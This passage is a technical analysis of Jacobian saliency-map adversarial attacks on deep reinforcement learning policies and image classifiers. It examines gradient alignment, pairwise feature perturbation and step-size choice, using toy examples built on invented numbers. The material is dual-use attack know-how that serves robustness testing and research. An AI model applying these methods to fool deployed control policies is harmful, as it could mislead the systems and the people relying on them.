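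If the tester has a complete model of the environment, a different method can choose harmful targets that are certain to be reachable. In *Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies via Model Checking*, Gross, Simão and colleagues (2022) define harm as a change in the probability of some event, such as a taxi picking up a passenger and never delivering them. For each state, they collect every action that the policy takes under some permitted alteration of a chosen feature. A model checker, a program that computes such probabilities from the model, then finds the combination of these actions that changes the probability most. The method needs no penalty for difficult targets, because it considers only actions that a permitted alteration produces. However, the model checker must be able to enumerate the states, and Gross and colleagues use integer features, which keep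 the permitted alterations finite. The StarCraft agent's continuous readings would have to be rounded to fit this method.

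## When one feature moves every action value together

Lin and colleagues found that single features of the StarCraft agent's input often failed JSMA's two conditions because each feature's derivatives were similar for every action. The victim's own health had the largest derivative in their heat map. They suggest that such a feature can affect the team's final reward whichever action the agent takes.

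Gradient alignment occurs when changing a feature moves all the action scores in the same direction by similar amounts. The shared movement doesn't affect which action the policy chooses, but it can make JSMA give a useful feature a score of zero. Lin and colleagues show the derivatives for a single observation and don't report how many features failed JSMA's conditions.

### State value and advantage

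Health can move every Q-value because a Q-value combines two quantities. The state value V(s) is the total future reward the policy can expect from state s if it acts as usual. The advantage A(s, a) is how much better or worse that expectation becomes if the policy takes action a now. The Q-value is their sum:

Q(s, a) = V(s) + A(s, a)

V(s) is the same for every action, so its derivative adds the same amount to every entry in a feature's row of the Jacobian. Only the advantages can make the entries differ. A healthier Stalker can have a higher expected reward whether it shoots, retreats or stands still, even if its health barely affects which of the three is best.

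*Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Schaul et al., 2015) describes a Q-network that computes the state value V and each action's advantage in separate streams, then adds them. Before adding, the network subtracts the average advantage from each advantage. Without this step, the split would be undetermined, because adding 5 to V and subtracting 5 from every advantage would give the same Q-values. With it, V equals the average of the Q-values, so the derivative of V with respect to a feature is the average of that feature's derivatives over all actions. This average is the common part, and each action's deviation from it is the action-specific part. An attacker can make the same split for an ordinary Q-network by averaging each row of the Jacobian.

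Wang and colleagues also mapped the derivatives of the two streams separately for Enduro, an Atari driving game. The value stream responded to the road, especially the horizon where new cars appear, and to the score display. The advantage stream responded when a car was immediately in front, but barely at all when the road ahead was clear. This suggests that alignment can vary from moment to moment within a single game.

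Saliency maps are weak evidence of what a policy has learned. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) collected 46 claims that researchers had based on saliency maps of reinforcement learning agents and found further experimental evidence for only three. In Breakout, they found strong saliency around a gap in the wall of bricks, but the pattern did not carry over when they mirrored the wall. An attacker can use the derivatives without knowing what explains their values. But Lin and colleagues' explanation of the effect of health is an interpretation of this kind, and they did not test it separately.

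The state value can be much larger than the differences between action values. After training on the Atari game Seaquest, Wang and colleagues found an average state value of about 15 and an average gap of about 0.04 between the best and second-best Q-values. A change that raised only the state value by 1% would raise every Q-value by 0.15, nearly four times that gap, without changing which action the policy chooses. These figures are values rather than derivatives, so they show only that strong alignment between the Q-values' gradients is plausible.

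Softmax policies should be less prone to this effect. Training fits Q-values to total reward, so they have to include the state value, which all actions share. In a softmax policy, only differences between logits affect the probabilities, so a training loss based on the probabilities does not push the logits to follow the state value. This is an inference from the formulas, and the logits' derivatives may still have a nonzero common part. Few single pixels passed the saliency test on the logits of the 2015 digit network either.

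### When the test rejects a useful feature

The 2015 formulas show exactly when alignment makes a feature score zero, although neither Papernot and colleagues nor Lin and colleagues derive the condition. Suppose there are K actions. For one feature, let c be the common part of the derivatives and d the target's action-specific part. The action-specific parts of all K actions add up to zero, so those of the other actions add up to −d. The two quantities in the saliency map become:

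- α = c + d
- β = (K − 1)c − d

When a feature has a positive c, the map for increasing features requires a negative β, so d must exceed (K − 1)c. The map for decreasing features requires a negative α, so d must be below −c. In either case, the map's other condition then holds automatically. If d lies between −c and (K − 1)c, the feature scores zero on both maps. When c is negative, d must be above |c| for the increasing map or below −(K − 1)|c| for the decreasing map.

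With five available actions, the attack will raise a feature with a positive c only if d is more than four times c. If an implementation counts all 11 outputs of the StarCraft agent, including currently unavailable actions, d must be more than ten times c. A tester should therefore leave unavailable actions out of β, since the policy cannot choose them.

The conditions also ignore which action currently has the highest score. The attacker needs to increase the margin, which is the target's score minus the highest other score. For example, if a policy has Q-values of 1.00, 0.80 and 0.50 and action 2 is the target, the margin is −0.20.

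| | action 1 | action 2 (target) | action 3 | c | d | JSMA score | change in margin per unit increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | 2.0 | 2.3 | 2.0 | 2.10 | 0.20 | 0 | +0.3 |
| x2 | −2.0 | −1.8 | −2.1 | −1.97 | 0.17 | 0 | +0.2 |
| x3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | −0.5 | −0.07 | 0.17 | 0.03 | −0.1 |

Increasing x1 or x2 would help the attacker, but both features score zero because each moves every Q-value in the same direction. Increasing x1 raises them all (α = 2.3, β = 4.0), while increasing x2 lowers them all, though the target's falls most slowly (α = −1.8, β = −4.1). JSMA instead increases x3, which passes the test with α = 0.1 and β = −0.3. This hurts the attack, because action 1 gains 0.2 per unit while the target gains only 0.1. β is negative only because the Q-value of action 3, which was already the lowest, falls quickly.

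The value of d is exactly one sixth for both x2 and x3, so the test accepts one and rejects the other only because their common parts differ.

If the derivatives stay constant, the attack keeps raising x3 until it reaches its maximum, then stops with action 1 further ahead than before. Raising x1 by just over 0.67 would have made the policy choose action 2, but no change to x3 alone can do so. Lowering x3 narrows the gap between actions 1 and 2, but action 3 becomes the highest-valued action after a decrease of about 0.71, and action 2 would need a decrease of 2.0 to match action 1.

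An untargeted attack could use x3, since decreasing it by just over 0.71 changes the action. The targeted attack could also succeed by scoring x1 and x2 as a pair, because the effects they have on all action values in common nearly cancel.

### Scoring differences between actions

The simplest fix is to subtract the common part from every derivative before applying the saliency map. This sets c to zero, so α equals d and β equals −d, and any feature with a nonzero d qualifies under one of the two maps with a score of d². For a duelling network, this amounts to attacking the advantages after the network has subtracted their average. In the example, x1 now ranks first with a score of 0.040. But x2 and x3 tie at 0.028, and the attack would still raise x3, because d compares the target with the average action rather than with the leading action.

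The derivative of the margin gives the right comparison because it subtracts the leading rival's derivative from the target's, which cancels the part they share. The attacker raises features for which this derivative is positive and lowers those for which it is negative. In the example, the attacker starts by raising x1. Combey and colleagues describe an attack by Carlini and Wagner that minimises almost the same quantity, the highest rival logit minus the target's, counted as zero once the target leads.

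The derivative of the margin includes only one rival action at a time. It can change abruptly when another action becomes the highest-valued rival, so the attacker has to recompute it after each step. For x3, the derivative suggests a decrease but does not show that action 3 will soon overtake both of the others.

A softmax takes all the rivals into account. It turns the three Q-values in the example into probabilities of 41%, 34% and 25%. The derivative of the target's probability p is

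p × (the target's derivative − the probability-weighted average of all the derivatives)

Because the probabilities add up to 1, the weighted average contains the common part exactly once, and it cancels. Raising x1, x2 or x3 increases the target's probability at a rate of 0.067, 0.053 or 0.037, respectively. The saliency score is the square of this rate, so x1 again ranks first. Raising x3 still increases the target's probability because the target gains probability from action 3, even though the target falls further behind action 1.

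Dividing the Q-values by a temperature before applying the softmax changes how much weight the best action gets. At a very high temperature, all actions have nearly equal probabilities, and the ranking of features approaches the ranking by d. At a very low temperature, the best action gets almost all the weight, and the ranking approaches the ranking by margin. In the example, the derivative for x3 turns negative, as it should, once the temperature is below about 0.28. On Seaquest, a temperature of 1 would give the best action only about 4% more weight than the second-best when their Q-values differ by 0.04. A tester who adds a softmax to a Q-network should therefore choose a temperature that suits the gaps between its Q-values.

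Papernot and colleagues avoided softmax derivatives because of their extreme values, but the formula above suggests that this is less of a problem for ranking features. The factor p is the same for every feature, so a tiny p shrinks all the scores without changing their order, as long as the computer can still represent them. In ordinary 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, the squared score can round to zero when p is below about 10⁻²³. Ranking features by the derivative of log p avoids this because the factor p disappears.

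In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner call the logit version of the attack JSMA-Z and the softmax version JSMA-F. They point out that Papernot and colleagues switched to the softmax version when testing networks protected by defensive distillation, where that version works badly. Wiyatno and Xu note that an attacker can get around this defence by dividing the logits by a constant, as a higher temperature does. This suggests that the derivatives had become too small to use but still contained the information the attack needed.

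WJSMA, the weighted version of JSMA by Combey and colleagues, multiplies each rival's derivative by that rival's probability before adding them up to get β. It still requires α and β to have opposite signs, so the common part does not cancel. Both x1 (α = 2.3, weighted β = 1.32) and x2 (α = −1.8, weighted β = −1.35) therefore still score zero. WJSMA accepts x3 and raises it, as JSMA does.

Combey and colleagues derive the weighting from the derivative of log p, which is positive for x1. They require α to be positive and the weighted β to be negative, which guarantees that the target's probability rises. These conditions are not necessary, since x1 fails them even though raising it increases the target's probability almost twice as fast as raising x3 does. The guarantee does not extend to the margin, as x3 shows. Another variant, TJSMA, also multiplies a feature's α and β by the feature's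 distance from its upper limit. For a single feature this cannot change either sign, so TJSMA also rejects x1 and x2. The improvements that Combey and colleagues report for both variants on images therefore do not show that either solves the problem of alignment.

| Scoring rule | x1 | x2 | x3 | first change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JSMA | 0 | 0 | 0.03 | raise x3 |
| WJSMA | 0 | 0 | 0.0043 | raise x3 |
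| common part subtracted | 0.040 | 0.028 | 0.028 | raise x1 |
| softmax probability | 0.0045 | 0.0028 | 0.0013 | raise x1 |
| derivative of the margin | 0.3 | 0.2 | −0.1 | raise x1 |

The sizes of the scores are comparable only within a row. All of these results are calculated from invented numbers, so they do not show how often the rules would disagree on a trained policy.

Wiyatno and Xu's measurements give some indirect support for taking account of the leader. On handwritten digits, their targeted attack needed nearly three times as many pixels with logits as with probabilities. Their untargeted attack, which lowers the current class's score instead of raising a target's, needed 20.0 pixels with logits and 18.8 with probabilities, so most of the disadvantage of logits disappeared. This could be because the untargeted map has a separate term for the leading class, whereas the targeted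 map on logits adds that class to the eight other rivals. But Wiyatno and Xu did not test this explanation, and they scored pairs of pixels rather than single ones.

### The same problem in explaining a policy

Methods for explaining a policy's decisions also have to distinguish features that affect which action it chooses from features that change every action's value by a similar amount. *Explain Your Move* (Puri, Verma et al., 2019) illustrates this with a chess position in which Stockfish traps Black's rook and queen with a bishop move. White's queen plays no part in the tactic, but removing it changes the values of all White's moves by roughly the same amount, so two earlier methods marked it as important.

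Their alternative, SARFA, removes or blurs one feature at a time and compares the Q-values before and after. It combines two numbers:

- Δp is the fall in the softmax probability of the action that the policy chose. If the change shifts all the Q-values equally, Δp is zero.
- K is 1/(1 + D), where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much the relative probabilities of the remaining actions have changed. K is 1 if they have not changed and approaches 0 as the change grows. (It is unrelated to the number of actions, K, above.)

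The feature's score is the harmonic mean of K and Δp, 2KΔp/(K + Δp), which is low if either number is low. Δp resembles the softmax derivative in the previous section, but it measures the effect of a whole change to the feature rather than a rate of change, and it is for the chosen action rather than a target action. SARFA needs no derivatives, so it also works on programs such as Stockfish that are not fully differentiable.

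Puri and colleagues gave 15 chess puzzles to 40 players. The players solved 72.41% of them with SARFA's saliency maps, 56.67% with no map, and 40.84% and 24.60% with maps from the two earlier methods. The result supports removing shared effects from an explanation, although the methods also differ in other ways. A map that helps a player solve a puzzle also may not identify a useful feature to attack.

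An attacker could use SARFA's Δp, computed for the target action, but SARFA's second number would often be counterproductive. In the same chess position, removing a black pawn raises the value of a different bishop move and leaves the chosen move's value unchanged. SARFA gives the pawn a low score because it is irrelevant to the move Stockfish played, but it is a good feature to change if the attacker's target is the other bishop move. SARFA also scores each feature separately, so it would miss features that work only in combination. Puri and colleagues list this separate scoring as a limitation.

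### Alignment and the cost of an attack

Alignment can also make a policy actually harder to fool. In *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, Hein and Andriushchenko (2017) prove a lower bound on the input change needed to alter a classifier's decision. For each other class, they divide the top class's lead in score by the largest difference between the two scores' gradients within a region around the input. The smallest of these ratios is the bound, provided it does not extend beyond that region. If the scores are linear, the bound is exact.

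The size of the gradient difference depends on how the attacker measures the perturbation. For the L1 norm (the sum of the absolute changes), it is the largest absolute difference for any single feature. For the L-infinity norm (the largest absolute change), it is the sum of the absolute differences over all features. If the derivatives in the example are constant, forcing action 2 takes a perturbation with an L1 norm of at least 0.2/0.3, or about 0.67, which the attacker can reach by raising x1 alone. The L-infinity norm must be at least 0.2/0.6, or about 0.33, and reaching that minimum requires raising x1 and x2 and lowering x3 by 0.33 each.

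These calculations use only the differences between derivatives, so the common part does not affect the size of the perturbation needed. Hein and Andriushchenko note that earlier work had proposed bounding each score's gradient separately, which gives a valid but looser guarantee. It can be much looser under strong alignment. In the example, the separate derivatives for x1 are 2.0 and 2.3, which would guarantee only that forcing action 2 requires a perturbation with an L1 norm of at least 0.2/4.3, or about 0.05.

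A feature can become more aligned because its common part grows or because its action-specific parts shrink. The two cases have different consequences for the attacker. Suppose that the Q-values in the example stay the same and the attacker can change only x1:

| | derivatives for x1 | JSMA score | increase needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| original policy | 2.0, 2.3, 2.0 | 0 | 0.67 |
| larger common part | 20.0, 20.3, 20.0 | 0 | 0.67 |
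| smaller action-specific parts | 2.0, 2.03, 2.0 | 0 | 6.67 |

The second policy is as easy to fool as the first, even though its derivatives are far more aligned. The third needs a change ten times as large, which is impossible if x1 runs from −1 to 1. JSMA gives x1 a score of zero in every case, so it cannot distinguish a policy that resists changes to x1 from one that is easy to fool by changing it. Dividing the score gap by the derivative of the margin does distinguish them, at least for changes small enough that the derivatives stay roughly constant.

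The score gap matters as much as the derivatives, which fits Lin and colleagues' report that searches failed for targets with a large gap. If the gap and the action-specific derivatives both halve, the perturbation needed to switch the action stays the same size. This may happen in Enduro when the road is clear, since the choice of action then matters little and the Q-values are probably close together. A small perturbation could still switch the action then, but the switch would do little harm.

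## Perturbing features in pairs and larger groups

Lin and colleagues dealt with the alignment they saw in the StarCraft agent by changing two features at a time. The 2015 attack on digits already scored pairs, but d-JSMA uses a single formula for both increases and decreases, so the attacker no longer fixes the direction for the whole run. Wiyatno and Xu had done the same for images in 2018 with Maximal JSMA, which picks the best pair of pixels over both directions and all classes.

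### One round of d-JSMA

For two features i and j, the attacker adds up their derivatives. α is now the sum of the target action's two derivatives, and β is the sum of every other action's derivatives for both features:

α = ∂Qₜ/∂xᵢ + ∂Qₜ/∂xⱼ

β = Σₖ≠ₜ (∂Qₖ/∂xᵢ + ∂Qₖ/∂xⱼ)

The pair's score is:

- 0 if α × β is positive
- −α × β otherwise

The attacker takes the pair with the highest score and adds the step size θ to both features if α is positive, or subtracts it from both if α is negative. If the network still does not choose the target, the attacker computes a new Jacobian and repeats, up to a maximum number of rounds.

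In the three-feature example from the previous section, the Q-values are 1.00, 0.80 and 0.50, and action 2 is the target. There are three possible pairs:

| pair | action 1 | action 2 (target) | action 3 | α | β | score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 and x2 | 0.0 | 0.5 | −0.1 | 0.5 | −0.1 | 0.05 |
| x1 and x3 | 2.2 | 2.4 | 1.5 | 2.4 | 3.7 | 0 |
| x2 and x3 | −1.8 | −1.7 | −2.6 | −1.7 | −4.4 | 0 |

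Only x1 and x2 pass, and α is positive, so the attacker raises both. With a theta of 0.1, the Q-values become 1.00, 0.85 and 0.49. The margin rises from −0.20 to −0.15, a rate of 0.5 per unit step. If the derivatives stay constant, actions 1 and 2 are tied after four rounds and the policy switches to action 2 in the fifth. The switch requires raising each feature by just over 0.40, for a total L1 change of just over 0.80.

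The scoring formula allows a feature to be paired with itself, so an implementation that fills in the whole table of pairs can select such a pair by mistake. Pairing x3 with itself doubles both of its derivatives, which gives an α of 0.2, a β of −0.6 and a score of 0.12. This is more than twice the score of the pair x1 and x2, so the attack would raise x3 and push the target further behind.

The published update also sets no limits, so a tester has to keep each feature inside its valid range. The derivatives can change sign after a step, so an attack that freely chooses its direction may raise a pair in one round, lower it in the next and keep alternating until the rounds run out. Wiyatno and Xu prevent this by recording which way each pixel last moved and dropping a pixel from the search once a step reverses the previous one. The equations for d-JSMA include no such record.

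### Why the common parts have to cancel

The split into common and action-specific parts explains which pairs pass. (This derivation, like the other calculations on the example, is new here and not a result from the papers.) Let C be the sum of the two features' common parts, D the sum of the target's two action-specific parts, and K the number of actions. Then:

- α = C + D
- β = (K − 1)C − D

These formulas have the same form as those for one feature, so the same test applies. The common parts of x1 and x2 are 2.10 and −1.97, which add up to a C of 0.13. Their action-specific parts add up to a D of 0.37. With three actions and a positive C, the attack raises the pair if D exceeds 2C, or 0.27, so this pair passes. With five actions, D would have to exceed 4C, so the common parts would have to cancel more closely.

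Two features that fail the single-feature test can pass as a pair only if their common parts have opposite signs, as those of x1 and x2 do; that is, one feature must raise the action values in general and the other must lower them. A feature with a positive common part c fails when its d lies between −c and (K − 1)c. If two such features both fail, adding their inequalities shows that the pair's D lies between −C and (K − 1)C, so the pair fails too. The same holds for two features with negative common parts.

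For the StarCraft agent, this suggests that the victim's health and shield would make a poor pair, since more of either probably raises every Q-value. The attack would be more likely to pair one of them with an enemy's health, if the agent's Q-values are lower when it faces healthier enemies. Lin and colleagues do not report which pairs the attack used.

The test can also select a partner that hurts the attack. Suppose x2 is unavailable because it is already at its maximum, and a fourth feature, x4, has derivatives of −2.0, −2.15 and −2.2. Raising x1 and x4 together changes the three Q-values at rates of 0.0, 0.15 and −0.2, so the pair passes with a score of 0.03. But x4 lowers the target's Q-value faster than action 1's, so the margin rises at a rate of only 0.15, compared with 0.3 for x1 alone. Because the margin rises half as fast and the attacker changes two features instead of one, the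 total L1 change is four times as large, about 2.67 instead of 0.67. The pair passes because x4 cancels the part of x1's effect that is common to all three actions, but that part has no effect on the policy's choice.

### Letting one feature rise while the other falls

d-JSMA moves both features in the same direction, and so does Maximal JSMA. As a result, the outcome can depend on how the developer happened to encode the observation. Suppose x2 measures closeness to a wall and the developer had recorded distance from the wall instead. The derivatives of x2 would change sign to 2.0, 1.8 and 2.1, and the policy would behave exactly as before. But now no pair passes. Raising x1 and x2 together raises all three Q-values by about 4 per unit, and the two pairs that include x3 fail as well. d-JSMA would have no change to make, although the policy is no harder to fool.

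A simple extension removes this dependence. As well as the sum of the two features' derivatives, the attacker scores the difference:

- α = αᵢ − αⱼ
- β = βᵢ − βⱼ

Here αᵢ and βᵢ are the single-feature values for feature i. A pair qualifies if α and β have opposite signs. The attacker then moves feature i in the direction given by the sign of α and moves feature j the other way. In the re-encoded example, the difference between x1 and x2 has an α of 0.5 and a β of −0.1, the same as before, so the attacker raises x1 and lowers x2. In the original encoding, none of the three differences meets the condition, and the extension changes nothing.

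By the argument above, two features that fail separately can pass as a sum only if their common parts have opposite signs, and as a difference only if those parts have the same sign. An attacker who tries both the sum and the difference covers both cases but must compute twice as many scores.

*Adversarial Examples in Constrained Domains* (2020) describes an adaptive version of JSMA that perturbs single features and chooses a direction for each, and reports that it improved the attack's success rate. However, a feature still qualifies only if α and β have opposite signs, so this version would reject x1 and x2 just as the original does.

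Giving an attack more options in each round does not always reduce the number of pixels it changes. On handwritten digits, using logit derivatives, Wiyatno and Xu's Maximal JSMA, which can increase or decrease pixels, changed 15.3 on average. Their untargeted attacks changed 20.0 when they could only increase pixels and 19.0 when they could only decrease them. But on pictures of clothing, Maximal JSMA changed 22.0 pixels, against 19.6 for the attack that only increased them, and on small colour photographs it changed 25.7 against 22.6. Maximal JSMA also chooses among all the classes in every round, so the direction of change is not the only difference between the attacks. However, they all take the highest-scoring pair in each round, and this can lead to more changes in total.

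### When one feature is cheaper than two

The pair passes the saliency test, but using it to change the action takes an L1 perturbation of 0.80, which is 20% more than the 0.667 needed when raising x1 alone.

If the scores respond linearly and the target action has only one rival to overtake, changing a pair of features never achieves a smaller L1 norm than changing the best single feature. This follows from the lower bound by Hein and Andriushchenko in the previous section. Let m be the derivative of the margin with respect to a feature, which is 0.3 for x1 and 0.2 for x2 in the example. The L1 norm of a successful perturbation is at least the gap divided by the largest |m|, no matter how many features change, and changing only the feature with the largest |m| achieves this minimum. Changing two features by the same amount closes the gap by at most the average of their |m| values per unit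 of L1 norm, which is 0.25 in the example, compared with 0.3 for x1 alone. When changing one feature is enough, it also has a smaller L0 norm than changing two, because the L0 norm counts the changed features.

When the target action has several rivals, changing two features can require a smaller total change than changing one. Suppose the target's score is 0.2 below that of each of two other actions. One feature lowers only the first rival's score and another lowers only the second's, both at a rate of 1. Neither feature is enough alone, but changing both by just over 0.2 succeeds with a total (L1) change of just over 0.4. A third feature that lowers both rivals' scores at a rate of 0.4 would also succeed, but it would have to change by just over 0.5. The pair has no such advantage in the three-feature example, because action 3 stays well behind when x1 rises.

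### When a group does better

In practice, the main reason to change several features is that each one can move only so far. If the cap is 0.5, raising x1 alone by 0.5 brings the margin only to −0.05 and the attack fails, but raising x2 by 0.5 as well brings it to +0.05 and the attack succeeds. A feature's range can have the same effect as a cap. If x1 runs from −1 to 1 and is already at 0.6, it can rise by only 0.4.

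Perturbing features in groups also reduces the L-infinity norm of the perturbation, since each feature has to change less. The table shows the changes at which actions 1 and 2 tie, so a successful attack needs slightly larger ones.

| change | L0 | L1 | L-infinity | possible with a cap of 0.5? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| raise x1 | 1 | 0.667 | 0.667 | no |
| raise x1 and x2 equally | 2 | 0.80 | 0.40 | yes |
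| raise x1 by 0.5, then x2 by 0.25 | 2 | 0.75 | 0.50 | yes |
| raise x1 and x2, lower x3, all equally | 3 | 1.00 | 0.333 | yes |

When each feature's change is capped, the smallest L1 perturbation comes from changing the most effective feature up to its limit, then the next most effective. This has a smaller L1 norm than changing both features equally because it relies as much as possible on x1, the more effective feature. d-JSMA cannot produce this perturbation in its usual rounds because it always changes both features of a pair by the same amount.

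*Robustness and invariance properties of image classifiers* (Modas, 2022) measured how much range limits matter for large photographs. One attack searched for the change with the smallest L1 norm and ignored the limits on pixel values. It fooled an image network almost every time by changing 0.037% of the pixels on average, but many of the new values fell outside the valid range. When Modas clipped them to that range, the success rate fell to 13%. An attack can keep the L1 norm small by changing very few features only if those features can move far enough.

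SparseFool, which Modas describes as a remedy, follows the order in the third row of the table. It first estimates a nearby point at which the network is about to change its decision. At that point, it calculates the derivative of the difference between two classes' scores with respect to each feature. It then changes the feature with the largest derivative by the full amount needed to switch the decision. If the feature reaches its limit first, SparseFool sets it aside and moves on to the feature with the next-largest derivative. It then checks the network's decision and, if that hasn't changed, repeats the process from a new estimated point.

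### Pairs and the shape of the Q-value surface

Lin and colleagues also argue for pairs on the grounds that considering two features' gradients at once gives "more accurate estimations for the output Q-value contour of the model". If this means a better prediction of how the Q-values change, the formula does not support it. The pair's α and β are sums of first derivatives already in the Jacobian, so they give the same linear prediction used for single features, applied to a change in two features.

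A more accurate description would need second derivatives, which measure how the slopes themselves change. If the attacker raises both features by θ, the change in an action's score is approximately

θ(gᵢ + gⱼ) + ½θ²(hᵢᵢ + hⱼⱼ + 2hᵢⱼ)

where gᵢ and gⱼ are the first derivatives, hᵢᵢ and hⱼⱼ are each feature's own second derivatives, and hᵢⱼ measures how a change in one feature alters the effect of the other. The pair map contains only the first term. For a single feature, the part left out is ½θ²hᵢᵢ. If the two features curve equally and do not interact, the error for the pair is twice as large as for one feature, because the attack has moved twice as far in total.

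The claim would be right in a narrower sense if the attacker split the same total change between the two features. With steps of θ/2 each and no interaction, the error would be half that of a single step of θ. But d-JSMA moves each feature by the full θ, and Lin and colleagues do not measure the accuracy of either prediction. Their other point, that pairs give the attack better options, is easier to defend because every pair adds a direction that the single-feature map does not include.

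Two features interact when changing both can achieve something that changing either alone does not. The toy network from the first section, which learned the logical AND of two inputs, is an example. When both inputs are near 0, its output and both derivatives are also near 0. Raising only one input to 1 leaves the output near 0, while raising both brings it close to 1. The pair map would not reveal that both inputs need to change, because it adds the two derivatives and their sum is also near 0.

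An attacker could look for interactions by running the network on each candidate change. With 96 features, there are 4,560 pairs and four combinations of directions for each pair, so each round takes 18,240 runs. This is manageable for a small network but far slower than reading the scores from one Jacobian. Papernot and colleagues tried formulas based on second derivatives to predict which images would be hard to attack, but settled on the simpler adversarial distance described earlier. They did not use second derivatives to choose pairs.

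### The number of groups to search

A set of n features contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, and the number of groups grows quickly with their size:

| observation | features | pairs | triples | groups of four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LunarLander | 8 | 28 | 56 | 70 |
| Highway driving task | 25 | 300 | 2,300 | 12,650 |
| StarCraft agent | 96 | 4,560 | 142,880 | 3,321,960 |
| Four 84 by 84 frames | 28,224 | about 398 million | about 3.7 trillion | about 26 quadrillion |

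Mohan and colleagues use two environments, LunarLander and a highway task. If features in a group can move in different directions, the number of scores doubles for pairs and quadruples for triples. For the StarCraft agent, that would mean 9,120 scores for pairs and 571,520 for triples in each round.

For short observations, the search takes little computation. The attacker computes the Jacobian once per round whatever the group size, and scoring each pair then takes only a few additions and a multiplication. Lin and colleagues mention groups of more than two as a way to make the attack more efficient, but point out that the computation grows as n to the power of the group size. At 96 features, triples would still be practical. With Atari frames, even pairs are demanding, because storing 398 million scores at four bytes each takes about 1.6 gigabytes, and the attacker needs new scores in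 every round.

The pair search is necessary only because the saliency score is a product. For a pair that the attacker raises, it multiplies out to

−(αᵢβᵢ + αⱼβⱼ + αᵢβⱼ + αⱼβᵢ)

The last two terms combine one feature's α with the other's β, so the value of a feature depends on its partner. The best pair therefore may not contain the features that score highest individually. In the example, only x3 has a positive score by itself, but the best pair is x1 and x2. An implementation that ranks features separately and takes the top two would change x3 and then have no basis for choosing between x1 and x2, which both score zero.

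The derivative of the margin has no such cross terms. If the attacker can choose each feature's direction, a pair changes the margin at a rate of |mᵢ| + |mⱼ|, so the best pair is the two features with the largest |m|, and the best group of any size is found the same way. In the example, |m| is 0.3 for x1, 0.2 for x2 and 0.1 for x3, so the best pair is x1 and x2, which d-JSMA had to find by searching. With 28,224 features, the attacker ranks 28,224 numbers instead of scoring 398 million pairs.

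Modas's timings fit this difference in computation. On handwritten digits, JSMA took 0.66 seconds per image and SparseFool, which ranks features, took 0.14. On small colour photographs, which have 3,072 features and about 4.7 million pairs, JSMA took 6.28 seconds on one network and 8.73 on another, while SparseFool took 0.34 and 0.69. Modas did not run JSMA on large photographs because searching all the pairs would have taken too long.

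SparseFool also changed fewer pixels, a median of 1.66% on the digits against 4.85% for JSMA. The comparison slightly favours SparseFool, because it moves towards the nearest wrong class while Modas gave JSMA a random target, although any wrong class counted as a success for both. The two attacks differ in too many ways to attribute the result to the scoring rule alone. Still, SparseFool shows that an attack can change few features without a pair search.

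### The missing comparison of one feature with two

Lin and colleagues don't report a comparison between perturbing single features and perturbing pairs. They use "JSMA" for the pair map with a fixed step size and "d-JSMA" for the same map with a growing one, so every saliency attack they ran on the StarCraft agent used pairs. The high success rates show that an attack with pairs can work on this agent, but not that an attack on single features would have failed or that the attacks succeeded because the common parts were cancelled.

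There is also little evidence from images. Papernot and colleagues explain why they chose pairs but give no results for single pixels. Combey and colleagues wrote one-feature and two-feature versions of WJSMA, their probability-weighted attack. They say the two-feature version gave better results, even though each round takes more computation, but they give no figures for this comparison.

A tester could settle the question for a particular policy by running four attacks on the same observations with the same target actions:

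- the JSMA map on single features, with either direction allowed
- the pair map, with the two features free to move in opposite directions
- the single feature with the largest margin derivative
- the two features with the largest margin derivatives

All four attacks need the same cap on each feature and the same limit on total L1 cost. Limiting the number of rounds instead would favour the pair attacks, because they change two features by theta in each round. If the pair map beats the single-feature map but the single-feature margin ranking does just as well, the pairs were only compensating for the sign test. If both two-feature attacks beat both single-feature attacks, moving two features at once probably helps in itself, for instance because the features interact. Recording how often the single-feature map scores every feature zero would also be useful, since Lin and colleagues' case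 for pairs depends on that happening often.

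## Setting the step size and measuring the cost

In every round, a saliency attack moves the chosen features by theta and then recomputes the derivatives. Lin and colleagues found that no fixed theta worked well on the StarCraft agent, and that a large theta did not always work better than a small one. They hypothesize that the derivatives of the Q-values change quickly between nearby observations.

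Small and large steps can both fail, as a hypothetical policy with two actions shows. Suppose only one pair of features passes the saliency test. Raising both features by s changes the margin to −0.2 + s − s², with the target's score and the other action's score each contributing half of the change. The target leads only when s is between about 0.28 and 0.72.

| theta | rounds needed | final change to each feature | L1 cost |
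|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 6 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| 0.1 | 3 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| 0.2 | 2 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 0.9 | never succeeds | – | – |

If the attacker allows five rounds, a theta of 0.05 fails because the attack needs one more round. A theta of 0.9 jumps over the range in which the target action leads and ends with a margin of −0.11. The derivatives have changed sign at that point, so the attack alternates between it and the start. A theta of 0.5 succeeds but moves each feature by 0.50, when just over 0.28 would be enough.

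The best theta also depends on whether the tester counts changed pixels or measures straight-line (L2) distance. Wiyatno and Xu ran Maximal JSMA on handwritten digits with a theta of 1 and again with 0.1. The smaller step raised the average number of changed pixels from 14.9 to 31.5 but cut the L2 distance from 3.04 to 1.71. The success rate fell from 100% to 98.2%. The smaller step also changed more pixels and reduced the distance on clothing pictures and small colour photographs. They also capped each pixel's change at 0.5 in the small-step runs, so theta may not account for the whole difference.

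### Starting small and retrying

d-JSMA tries several step sizes at each decision. The attacker starts with a low theta and runs the attack for up to a maximum number of rounds. If the victim still doesn't choose the target, the attacker raises theta and tries again, until an attempt succeeds or theta reaches its maximum. The equations start from the unaltered observation, so a retry presumably discards the failed changes. Continuing from them might save rounds, but it would leave useless changes in the L1 cost.

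In the example, an attacker limited to five rounds per attempt fails with a step size of 0.05, then succeeds in three rounds with a step size of 0.1. The attack takes eight rounds of computation in total, and the perturbation has an L1 norm of 0.60.

If each retry starts afresh, d-JSMA succeeds on an observation whenever any theta on its list would succeed alone. It therefore can't do worse on that observation than the best fixed theta on the list. This guarantee doesn't extend to a whole game, because different actions lead to different observations.

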